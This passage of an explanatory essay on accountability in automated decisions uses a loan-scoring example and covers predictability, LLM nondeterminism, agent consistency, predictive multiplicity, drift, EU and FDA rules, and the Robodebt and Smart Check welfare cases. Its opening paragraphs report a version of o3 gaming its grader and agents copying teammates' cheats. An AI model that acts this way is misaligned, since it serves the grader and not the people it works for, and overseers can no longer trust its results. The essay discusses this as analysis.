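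Calling such models corrupt could make them scapegoats for the people who designed their training. The late version of o3 resembled a bribed official in that it served someone other than the people it was supposed to serve, and its written reasoning often made the choice explicit. But a bribed official betrays a known duty for private gain, and these experiments don't show that a model gains anything from a high score. OpenAI also chose what its grader rewarded. The case is closer to that of a bank that pays its loan officers for every loan they approve and then discovers that they approve bad ones. Most people would at least partly blame whoever designed the bonus.

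Vaid's results fit the word somewhat better, because people too break rules more readily when they see others get away with it. But the agents also learned a working method from a teammate's cheat, which may explain why many copied even cheats that had been rejected.

A model that does what it believes its grader rewards seems corruptible rather than corrupt, because anyone who controls the grader can steer the model. An insider at a bank could change who gets loans by adjusting how the grader scores loan refusals during training, without touching the threshold or the instructions. Someone who marks a single cheat as accepted in a record that many agents read may influence all of them. A bank that trains its own models or uses teams of agents should therefore require the same approvals, signatures and logs for its graders and shared records as for the model itself.

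## Predictability: knowing in advance how a system will decide

A bank can keep out every fraudster and dishonest employee and still surprise its applicants. A decision system is predictable to someone if that person can work out beforehand what it will do. Different people need to foresee different things:

- An applicant wants to know, before applying, whether the bank will approve the loan.
- An engineer wants to know how the system will behave on cases that weren't in the tests.
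- The bank's management wants to know the overall result, for instance that fewer borrowers will default.

People can sometimes predict a system's decisions without being able to predict the results, or the results without the decisions. If the bank publishes its loan rule, applicants can calculate their own scores, but nobody knows how many borrowers will default next year. Deep Blue's programmers expected it to win but couldn't foresee its moves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare this to an engineer who promises that an airplane is very safe without knowing how it will fly, or even whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. They doubt that anyone could give a better guarantee for a future general intelligence that works on problems nobody foresaw. A credit model does one narrow job, so a bank has less excuse for offering such a weak guarantee.

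### The case from law

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller explained what people need to plan around rules. He tells of a king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Each failure corresponds to a requirement, and a bank could fail in the same ways.

| Fuller's requirement | How a bank could break it |
|---|---|
| There are general rules | Staff decide each application by feel |
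| People can find out the rules | The bank keeps its formula secret |
| Rules apply to the future | It judges a March application by a threshold it set in April |
| Rules are clear | It asks for a "sound overall profile" |
| Rules don't contradict each other | It deducts points both for having a credit card and for not having one |
| People are able to comply | It demands five years at an address from people who arrived last year |
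| Rules don't change too often | It refits the formula every night |
| Officials follow the announced rules | It publishes a threshold of 6 and applies 7 when money is short |

Fuller thought that a complete failure on any one of these leaves a society without law, not just with bad law. His argument is about governments, and it is weaker for a bank because a refused applicant can go elsewhere. It applies in full to a welfare agency, and almost in full to banks if most of those in a country buy the same credit score.

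The main objection to following precedent is that it preserves mistakes. In 1896 the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation, and it took 58 years to reject that reasoning for public schools. A bank that always applies the loan rule will disadvantage newcomers every time. A model fitted to old decisions may be worse than a court in this respect, because judges can overrule a precedent or explain why a new case is different, while the model repeats the old pattern until someone refits it.

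But rules can change and still be predictable if the changes are announced in advance. The bank could announce in March that, from June, years at an address will count half as much, and applicants could plan around that. Courts often give less notice, since a judgment that overturns a precedent usually applies to events that have already happened.

### Same input, different output

The loan rule gives the same score to the same inputs every time, but a language model may not. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same loan file should always get the same answer.

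In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts, according to its paper *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The most common text appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

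The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it rounds the result back to 1,230, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch affects the order of the additions. The answer an applicant receives can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab found that exactly the same set of requests always produces the same outputs, so the variation does not come from processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought.

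The researchers fixed the problem by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix raised the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42. Later that month, other developers cut the average slowdown from about 62% to 34%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). LMSYS recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it is still slow. A third more computing time seems acceptable for a loan decision, but a bank that rents a model from another company can use the fix only if that company offers it.

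A model can give identical files identical answers and still be unpredictable. It might approve every file that says "1 year at this address" and refuse every otherwise identical file that says "moved in 12 months ago". The applicant cannot know in advance which wording will work.

### Agents that do the same task five times

Agents have more chances to vary because they take many steps, and a small difference early on can lead to a different result. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic two sets of tasks and ran each task five times. One set had 165 general tasks, such as finding facts on the web, and the other had 26 customer service cases, such as refunds and changed bookings. The models came out between early 2024 and mid-2026. For each task, the researchers calculated

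consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly predictable.

Average consistency was low for every model, and the newest models did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Overall reliability, which also covers reworded instructions, technical faults and how well an agent's confidence matches its results, rose only slightly over 24 months, far less than accuracy. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of doing a task. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions.

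Agents have become better at estimating how often they succeed, so when recent models report 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. On the general tasks, though, they are not noticeably better at telling which of their answers are wrong. A bank would need this ability to send the right files to a person. Rabanser and colleagues tested only one set-up for each set of tasks. They also used temperature 0 wherever the model allowed it, so agents at ordinary settings may be even less consistent.

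An average success rate hides these differences. Suppose two agents each process 100 loan files and get 90% right. The first gets the same 90 files right in every run, while the second has a 90% chance of getting any given file right in each run. Over five runs, the second agent gets only about 59 files right every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore measures reliability as the share of tasks that an agent completes in every run. The bank would much prefer the first agent, because the bank's staff could learn which kinds of file need a person.

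*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that banks and similar firms repeat test runs, with more runs where results vary or mistakes are costly. It advises firms to set minimum results before testing and to report each measure separately. A combined score could let high accuracy make up for poor consistency.

### Same accuracy, different decision

A perfectly repeatable formula can still be arbitrary in another way, because the bank might just as well have chosen a different one. Suppose its analysts also find this rule, which approves anyone with at least 4.5 points:

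points = 2 × income in units of 10,000 euros − 8 × debt ratio + 0.5 × years at the current address (at most 5)

Suppose too that both rules are equally accurate at predicting who will repay. They can still disagree about individuals.

| | First rule (6 points needed) | Second rule (4.5 points needed) |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant: 40,000 euros, ratio 0.45, 1 year | 4.5, refused | 4.9, approved |
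| A neighbour: 20,000 euros, ratio 0.30, 5 years | 6, approved | 4.1, refused |

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models with equal overall accuracy decide the same person's case differently. Two rules that are each right about 90% of applicants can disagree about as many as 20% if they are wrong about different people. A bank that refuses an applicant under one rule can explain the refusal truthfully, but it can't justify choosing that rule by its accuracy, because the other is equally accurate. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) quotes other researchers who call this a "crisis of justifiability". It also cites evidence that models disagree most about people near the decision threshold and that minority groups suffer disproportionately.

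To measure the problem, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 models on different random samples of the COMPAS data about reoffending. All 100 made the same prediction about one person and split evenly over another. The researchers define a person's self-consistency as the probability that two of the models, picked at random, agree about that person:

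self-consistency = 1 − (2 × B₀ × B₁) / (B × (B − 1))

Here B is the number of models, of which B₀ predict that the person won't reoffend and B₁ that they will. With 100 models, a unanimous prediction gives 1, a 90–10 split gives 0.82 and an even split gives just under 0.5.

When Cooper and colleagues used random forests, which combine many decision trees, about half the people in the COMPAS data had a self-consistency below 0.7. Nearly a quarter were at about 0.5, so picking one of these models to decide their cases would have been much like tossing a coin. But on another standard dataset, most people scored above 0.9. Cooper's team rarely found that one group faced clearly more arbitrary predictions than another, so the effect on minorities may depend on the data.

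Estimates of how common the problem is also depend on what counts as disagreement. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, trained 500 decision trees of comparable accuracy on COMPAS data and found conflicting predictions for about 48% of people. A prediction counts as conflicting if even one of the 500 trees differs from the rest, so they also calculate a conflict ratio for each person, the share of models in the minority. If 200 of 500 models approve a loan and 300 refuse it, the ratio is 0.4. The standard for "comparable" accuracy can also be loose. In a test on employment data, they accepted models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best.

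*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) offers more reassuring evidence from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Singh and Castillo built many alternatives to the tool from data on about 17,500 releases and found that similarly accurate models agreed much more often than in the theoretical worst case. All their models were simple scoring rules, which may partly explain the agreement.

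Researchers have proposed two main ways to handle cases where the models disagree. In one, from Cooper's team, the system makes no prediction if self-consistency is below a limit such as 0.75 and leaves the case to another process, such as a human decision. With random forests on the COMPAS data, this would exclude almost half of all cases. But in another dataset, the system would have been wrong about close to 40% of the excluded cases, compared with 8% of the rest.

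Singh and Castillo instead give each person the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. A bank that did the same would approve both the applicant and the neighbour. The bank itself would lose money on the extra bad loans, whereas in a prison system some of the harm from leniency may fall on victims of new crimes.

Human decision-makers may also reduce the effect of some of the arbitrariness. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university during one admissions cycle. They randomly varied which of two similarly accurate models supplied the score that admissions officers saw. The models put more than 70% of the applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. Applicants were therefore little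 affected by the choice of model, though the result also raises the question of how useful the scores were. The officers treated the score as one consideration among many, so the result is little evidence of what would happen at a bank that refuses everyone below a threshold.

### Same system, changed world

A model can become less accurate without changing because the world it describes changes, which is known as drift. Suppose working from home becomes common and reliable borrowers start to move more often. Years at an address then predict repayment less well, but the loan rule still gives a point for each one. Applicants can still predict the bank's decisions, but the bank's forecasts of defaults get worse. Refitting the rule improves those forecasts, but applicants who relied on the old formula may then be wrong about their chances. The bank therefore has to decide how much accuracy to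 give up to keep the rule the same.

Drift in lending is hard to notice early because borrowers may take years to default. The bank can get an earlier warning by checking whether new applicants differ from those in the data used to develop the rule, for example in how often they move. This check reveals changes in who applies, but not in how people with the same income and debts behave.

The provider of a rented language model may also replace the model without changing its name. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at distinguishing prime numbers from other numbers had fallen from 84% to 51%. A bank can protect itself by insisting on a fixed version and running, say, 1,000 old loan files through any new version before accepting it. If 30 decisions change, staff can read those files and find out why. Providers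 eventually retire old versions, so the bank can only postpone a change.

### What a bank can promise an applicant

A bank could let people estimate their score on its website before they apply. The estimate may differ from the final score, because the bank later checks payslips and credit records. A method called conformal prediction tells the bank how large a margin to state so that it is right 90% of the time. With 99 past applicants who used the calculator, it works like this:

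1. For each of them, take the difference between the estimate and the final score, ignoring the sign.
2. Sort these 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 1.2 points.
3. Tell each new applicant that the final score will be within 1.2 points of the estimate.

If the new applicant comes from the same population as the other 99, the calculator's error for them is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 errors from smallest to largest. The error is within the margin if it is among the 90 smallest, and the chance of that is 90%. This is true however the calculator works, so the bank could use the same method with a neural network that nobody understands.

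Someone with an estimate of 7.5 points can expect a final score between 6.3 and 8.7, and any score in that range is enough for the loan. Someone with an estimate of 6.5 can expect between 5.3 and 7.7, so they still don't know whether they will get it. The applicant with the stranger's car loan enters their true debt ratio of 0.25 and gets an estimate of 6.5. But the bank's records contain a ratio of 0.45, so the final score is 4.5, well below the range. The bank's promise allows for one miss in ten, so this miss doesn't break it, but it gives the applicant a good reason to ask which figures the bank used.

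The 90% is an average over people. Suppose 80% of applicants are long-term residents, whose scores fall within the margin 95% of the time, and 20% are newcomers, whose scores do so only 70% of the time because the credit agency confuses them with others more often. Then

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

The bank's statement is correct overall but misleading for every newcomer. The bank can fix this by calculating a separate margin from 99 past newcomers, but the 90% would then hold only on average across newcomers. Statisticians have proved that no method can guarantee 90% for each individual without further assumptions about the data, unless it gives ranges too wide to be useful. The share of applicants covered also depends on which 99 past cases the bank has. Another 99 would typically give a margin that covers between 87% and 93% of new applicants.

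The guarantee no longer holds if the process that produces the errors changes. If the credit agency starts to match records more loosely, errors will grow, and a new applicant's error will no longer be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If half the new errors exceed 1.2 points, the margin will be right only 50% of the time. The original calculation would not reveal this, so the bank has to keep counting how many final scores fall outside the stated range.

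### Where proof works

Formal verification provides a stronger guarantee, a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every possible input, including those nobody tested. In the loan rule, the weight on income is positive, which proves that a higher income with the same debt ratio and address can never lower the score.

Singh and Castillo build this kind of guarantee into their models for Catalan prisons by forbidding weights with the wrong sign, so progress in rehabilitation can't raise a prisoner's risk score. Prisoners may be unable to calculate their scores, but they can know that a gain in education won't count against them. Knowing this may help them plan their lives more than an accurate forecast would.

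Proofs are also possible for some neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system made up of 45 networks with 300 units each. They also showed that verifying such properties is NP-complete in general, so the time needed can rise steeply as networks grow. Later tools can handle larger networks.

With a language model, even stating the property to be proved is difficult. A bank might want to prove that two applications describing the same finances always get the same answer. This is easy to define when each application consists of three numbers, but nobody has a precise definition of when two free-form letters describe the same finances. Like the cryptographic proofs for audits, a proof about the model doesn't show that the credit agency's figures are right.

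### Accuracy, consistency and change in the law

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". It sets no figures, and the technical standards that might do so are unfinished. The requirement mainly concerns consistent performance. A language model could be 90% accurate on both Monday and Tuesday, yet approve an applicant on Monday and refuse the same file on Tuesday. The article also requires resilience to "inconsistencies", which a regulator might apply to such a case, but the wording is open to dispute.

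Frohnapfel and colleagues think the Act already requires more, because providers must document their systems' accuracy for "specific persons" and a model can't be reliable for someone about whom equally good models disagree. They suggest that providers give banks a tool that shows the conflict ratio for each applicant, so that a person can decide the doubtful cases. In their experiments, a few hundred models were often enough to estimate this ratio. That takes little compute for a small credit model but is unrealistic for a large language model. Their legal reading is also open to question, because the Act's phrase continues "or groups of persons", so a provider could probably comply by reporting accuracy for groups such as men and women. The researchers accept that using such a tool would go beyond what the Act now requires of deployers.

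Under the Act, an update is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan it in its first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A deployer that makes such a change takes over the provider's duties. A bank that buys a scoring model and refits it to its own customers could therefore become responsible for documentation and testing that it expected the vendor to handle.

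American law offers a stricter way to handle planned changes. In 2022 Congress confirmed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve changes to a device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which under the FDA's guidance for AI describes

- the changes it intends to make,
- how it will develop, test and introduce each one, including the results a new version must achieve, and
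- the benefits and risks of the changes and how it will limit the risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A significant change outside the plan normally needs one. The FDA reviews the device manufacturer's plan, whereas under the EU's AI Act, providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own.

A bank could write a similar plan for the loan rule. No weight could change by more than 10% a quarter, and a new version would have to predict last year's defaults at least as well as the old one. Engineers and managers would then know roughly what to expect, but this might not be enough for an applicant near the threshold. If every weight moved 10% against the applicant with the corrected debt ratio, their score would fall from 6.5 to 7.2 − 2.75 + 0.9 = 5.35, and the bank would refuse the loan. The plan should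 therefore also require the bank to publish the new weights some weeks before it uses them.

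## Conflicts among the requirements, and two welfare systems tested against them

Steps that help a bank meet one of the five requirements can make another harder to meet. If it publishes the loan rule, applicants can work out their results in advance, but dishonest ones also learn which figures to fake. A bank can avoid some of these conflicts by organising its work differently, but in others it has to choose which requirement to put first.

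### Publishing a rule without helping cheats

Secrecy makes most sense where an authority chooses whom to inspect. If a welfare office announced that it investigates everyone with more than three recent addresses, a fraudster with four could report only three. Honest people would gain little from knowing this, since they don't plan their lives around inspections. Secrecy makes less sense for rules about who is entitled to a payment, because people can't stay under an income limit they don't know.

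For a loan rule, much depends on how hard each input is to fake.

| Input | Where the figure comes from | Safe to publish its weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Payslips, which the bank can check with the employer | Yes |
| Debt ratio | The credit agency's records | Yes |
| Years at address | The applicant's own claim | Only if the bank starts checking it |

Applicants who react to the weight on debt will mostly pay off debt, which suits the bank. The bank could ask for official proof of address or drop the address term from the rule. Suppose the rule is right about 90% of applicants with the address term and 89% without it. If the bank keeps the term and hides it, it makes one more correct decision per 100 applicants than if it drops the term, as long as the term stays secret.

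A lender's approval criteria may not stay secret for long. A broker who submits hundreds of applications will gradually learn what gets approved, but someone who applies once won't. Secrecy therefore works worst against professional cheats, and it makes mistakes harder for honest applicants to spot. The conflict between transparency and incorruptibility is unavoidable only for an input that predicts repayment well, is easy to fake and is expensive to check.

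### Correcting a rule that people rely on

A fixed model is easier to predict than a changing one, but it repeats its errors until somebody changes it. Correcting wrong data does not conflict with predictability. If the credit agency stops adding strangers' debts to people's files, an applicant who calculated 6.5 points will get 6.5 points, and nobody will have made plans based on the wrong figure.

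Changing a weight is harder. Suppose the bank halves the weight on years at the address, to help newcomers, and lowers the threshold from 6 points to 5.

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer: 45,000 euros, ratio 0.45, 1 year | 5.5, refused | 5, approved |
| Long-term resident: 25,000 euros, ratio 0.40, 5 years | 6, approved | 3.5, refused |

The newcomer would like the new rule to apply today, but the resident may already have ordered a kitchen because they qualified for a loan under the old rule. For three months, the bank could approve anyone who passes either rule, though it would have to accept some extra bad loans in that time. Criminal law in many countries does something similar, applying a new penalty to earlier offences only if it is lighter than the old one. But a transition isn't acceptable if the old rule is unlawful. An agency that finds it is demanding money people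 don't owe has to stop at once.

### Opening records without exposing people

Auditors learn most from records of individual decisions, and a leak of those records could do the most harm. Dutch authorities cite privacy and intellectual property when they refuse to release welfare algorithms, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). Rotterdam agreed to share an outline of its algorithm with journalists and accidentally sent the training data too, from which they learned a great deal about how the algorithm worked. Such data can be very private. *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*, from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes a city's welfare algorithm that used people's mental health history.

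Amsterdam and the same newsroom found a compromise for Smart Check, a model that screened welfare applications. EU data protection law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists wrote the tests, and the city ran them on the real data and sent back totals broken down by characteristics such as sex and citizenship. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls this the first arrangement of its kind that the newsroom knows of.

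The journalists had to trust the city's numbers. They saw no sign of manipulation, but the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The city could have made the arrangement safer by publishing a hash of the data before it saw the tests, so that a court could later confirm that nobody had swapped the data.

Totals can also reveal private information when groups are small. If only one migrant mother under 30 applied in a given month, a total for that group reveals her result. At some point, journalists who look for bias against such combinations of traits can't get a precise answer without compromising someone's privacy. Trade secrets are easier to handle, at least for public agencies. Amsterdam built Smart Check itself and could release the model, and an agency that buys a model can require access for auditors in the contract.

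### When disclosure shifts the blame

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, describe ten limits of transparency as a way to hold systems accountable. One is that transparency puts the burden on individuals to find, understand and act on information, so an organisation can then blame the people it informed.

Suppose the bank sends every applicant the figures it has recorded and allows 14 days for objections. The applicant whose record wrongly includes a stranger's car loan sees a debt ratio of 0.45, isn't sure what counts as debt and doesn't reply. When the error comes to light, the bank says that the applicant had a chance to correct it, and the applicant becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the credit agency's mistake.

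The bank can avoid this by not treating silence as proof that a figure is right. It can also give the information to people who know how to use it. *Transparent to whom?* argues that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. For the loan rule, that audience might be a regulator or a debt advice charity. An Australian welfare agency did treat missing explanations as evidence, which led to hundreds of thousands of false debts.

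### Robodebt

Robodebt is the common name for a debt recovery scheme that Australia's social security agency ran from 2015 to 2019. The agency compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their tax records and asked them about any differences. According to Services Australia, as the agency is now called, it calculated the debt by averaging the income in the tax records if a difference remained unexplained.

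Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax records often gave only a total for a much longer period. Suppose, with invented rates, that a benefit pays 500 dollars a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar of income above 100. Someone earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and claims nothing, then loses the job and earns nothing in the other 13. They report this correctly and receive 500 dollars in each fortnight without work. The tax records show 26,000 dollars for the year, so averaging assigns them an income of 1,000 dollars in all 26 fortnights.

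| Each fortnight without work | In reality | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | 0 | 450 |
| Benefit due | 500 | 50 |

The person appears to have received 450 dollars too much 13 times, and so to owe 5,850 dollars. They actually owe nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for a royal commission, writes on Austaxpolicy that averaging worked especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. If a student worked full-time from July to January and then started a course, averaging would spread the wages over months in which they earned nothing.

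Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised 1.73 billion dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongly collected over 750 million dollars from 381,000 of them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that the royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

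The formula is even simpler than the loan rule. It always produced the same debt from the same figures, and anyone with a calculator could check the result. But the debts were predictable only to the agency, because anyone who had read the Social Security Act would have expected it to use their actual income in each fortnight. The scheme broke the Act's rules for calculating income, according to the *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

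The debts were also easy to audit. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, compared the calculation with the Act and repeatedly rejected averaging while the scheme was running. But each ruling settled only one person's case. The tribunal didn't normally publish such first-level decisions, so other recipients couldn't learn from them, and the agency went on averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing the decisions that raise important legal questions. It also recommended giving independent experts access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and considering a public body to audit them.

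### Who answered for Robodebt

In her royal commission report, the former judge Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). She traced the failure to the people who had approved and defended the scheme. Before it began, government lawyers had advised that averaging would require a change in the law, but the proposal to Cabinet said no change was needed. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask an obvious question about this discrepancy. Morrison rejected the finding. In 2018 an outside law firm's draft advice concluded that averaging was unlawful, but the department never had the draft finalised.

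Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its conclusions in March 2026. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials in another department in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for a Cabinet committee. Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that the commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison.

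It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because it thought the admissible evidence too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions made during its investigation can't be used in a criminal trial. This is another conflict between requirements, because inquiries that can force people to answer often have to protect them from having those answers used against them in court. Such inquiries may find out more about what happened but make punishment harder.

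None of this is a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, since the formula did not learn and the lawyers had foreseen the problem. Technical safeguards against insiders wouldn't have helped much. A tamper-evident log would have shown that the agency applied its approved formula, but the corrupt conduct was in what officials told the people checking the scheme.

Taxpayers paid the compensation. In November 2020 the government agreed to repay 751 million dollars and add 112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The claimants' lawyers appealed against this settlement after the royal commission uncovered new evidence. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another 475 million dollars for about 125,000 claimants, an average of 3,800 dollars each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the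 total cost of the scheme to the government at more than 2.4 billion dollars. According to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the new payments were due before the end of 2026, eleven years after the scheme began.

### Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a scandal broke over the Dutch childcare benefits system, in which the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. The city wanted to use it to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examined the project together. Their findings appear in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and, in more technical form, in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an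 unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

When someone applied for welfare, a caseworker normally decided whether to send the application to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Smart Check was meant to take over this first screening. It used an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that works out a separate contribution for each input and adds them up:

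risk = f₁(assets) + f₂(number of addresses) + f₃(earlier benefits) + …

Each f is a curve that staff can look at, for instance to see how the risk changes with an applicant's assets. The model converted the sum into a score between 0 and 1 and flagged anyone above 0.56. It had 15 inputs, and the city left out sex, nationality, age and likely proxies such as postcodes.

A flag alone didn't determine the outcome of a case. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether the case deserved an investigation, another would investigate, and a third would make the decision. The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

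Objections from the Participation Council, an advisory committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, led the city to drop some inputs, including age. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone was disproportionate. When fraud is this rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases, as in the Horizon example, although Smart Check also searched for honest mistakes that affected payments.

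### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city tested its first model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators checked the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

| | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

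Applicants without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged. But the model's flags were wrong more often when the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The table therefore supports a complaint of bias against either group, depending on which of these measures the reader uses to judge fairness.

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Suppose it had achieved this by cutting wrong flags among non-citizens to 14 in 100 applicants, while still correctly flagging 35. Then 14 of the 49 flags for non-citizens, or 29%, would be wrong, compared with about 40% for Dutch citizens. The gap in the last row would grow from about 6 percentage points to 11. When the true rate of problems differs between groups, no realistic model can be equal on every measure.

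The first model treated applicants with non-Western nationalities worst, wrongly flagging them almost twice as often as Western applicants. In the training data, the city gave less weight to non-Western applicants with real problems and more weight to those without any. It did the reverse for Western applicants. This nearly removed the gap between the two groups but made the model worse for full-time parents, whom it already wrongly flagged more often than others.

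### The pilot and two readings of its failure

For about three months in 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 applications, this time with possible consequences for the applicants. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding cases that deserved investigation. The bias also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch citizens more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. The project had cost about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte.

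Part of the failure has a simple explanation. More than half the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If half the training cases deserved it but only 7% of real applications do, a score of 0.56 has to be adjusted:

odds = (0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

This is a probability of about 9%, so the city would have referred people for investigation who had a 91% chance of having done nothing to justify it. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have solved this problem, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

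Chance may have played a part. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 160 of 800 women and 131 of 800 men. Women would then have been wrongly flagged 22% more often than men, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time. The city also seems to have checked its corrected model on the same applications that revealed the first bias, which makes a correction look more reliable than it is. A second test on new applications, again without consequences for the applicants, might have exposed the problem before the pilot.

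People who worked on Smart Check think it was a promising experiment that ended too early. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, points out that ending the project meant going back to caseworkers, who have biases of their own. In the city's comparison, caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. On this view, the safeguards worked, because the city measured the errors, published a great deal and stopped before many people were affected.

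Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks the idea itself was wrong. De Zwart objects to judging people by data about others' past behaviour, and warned before the pilot that correcting one bias could leave others against people who belong to more than one group, such as migrant women. The Participation Council had also opposed the project on principle. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, says that when profiling is justified is among the questions that should be settled politically, and that the council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. De Zwart would prefer an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

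The pilot can't settle this disagreement, because de Zwart's objection would stand even if the results had been better, and a better model may still be possible. But the poor results weaken the argument that careful design makes such a system safe to introduce. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that discrimination can only really be established after it has happened. If so, a city that wants to use such a model needs to try it on a small scale and be ready to abandon it.

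### How soon the errors came to light

Side by side, the two systems did very differently on most of the requirements.

| Requirement | Robodebt | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Officials knew of legal doubts but kept the scheme going | One official had the power to end the pilot and used it |
| Transparency | A simple formula that many recipients didn't know about | An interpretable model that the city released to journalists |
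| Auditability | Tribunals could check single debts but not stop the scheme | The city measured errors by group against aims it had set beforehand |
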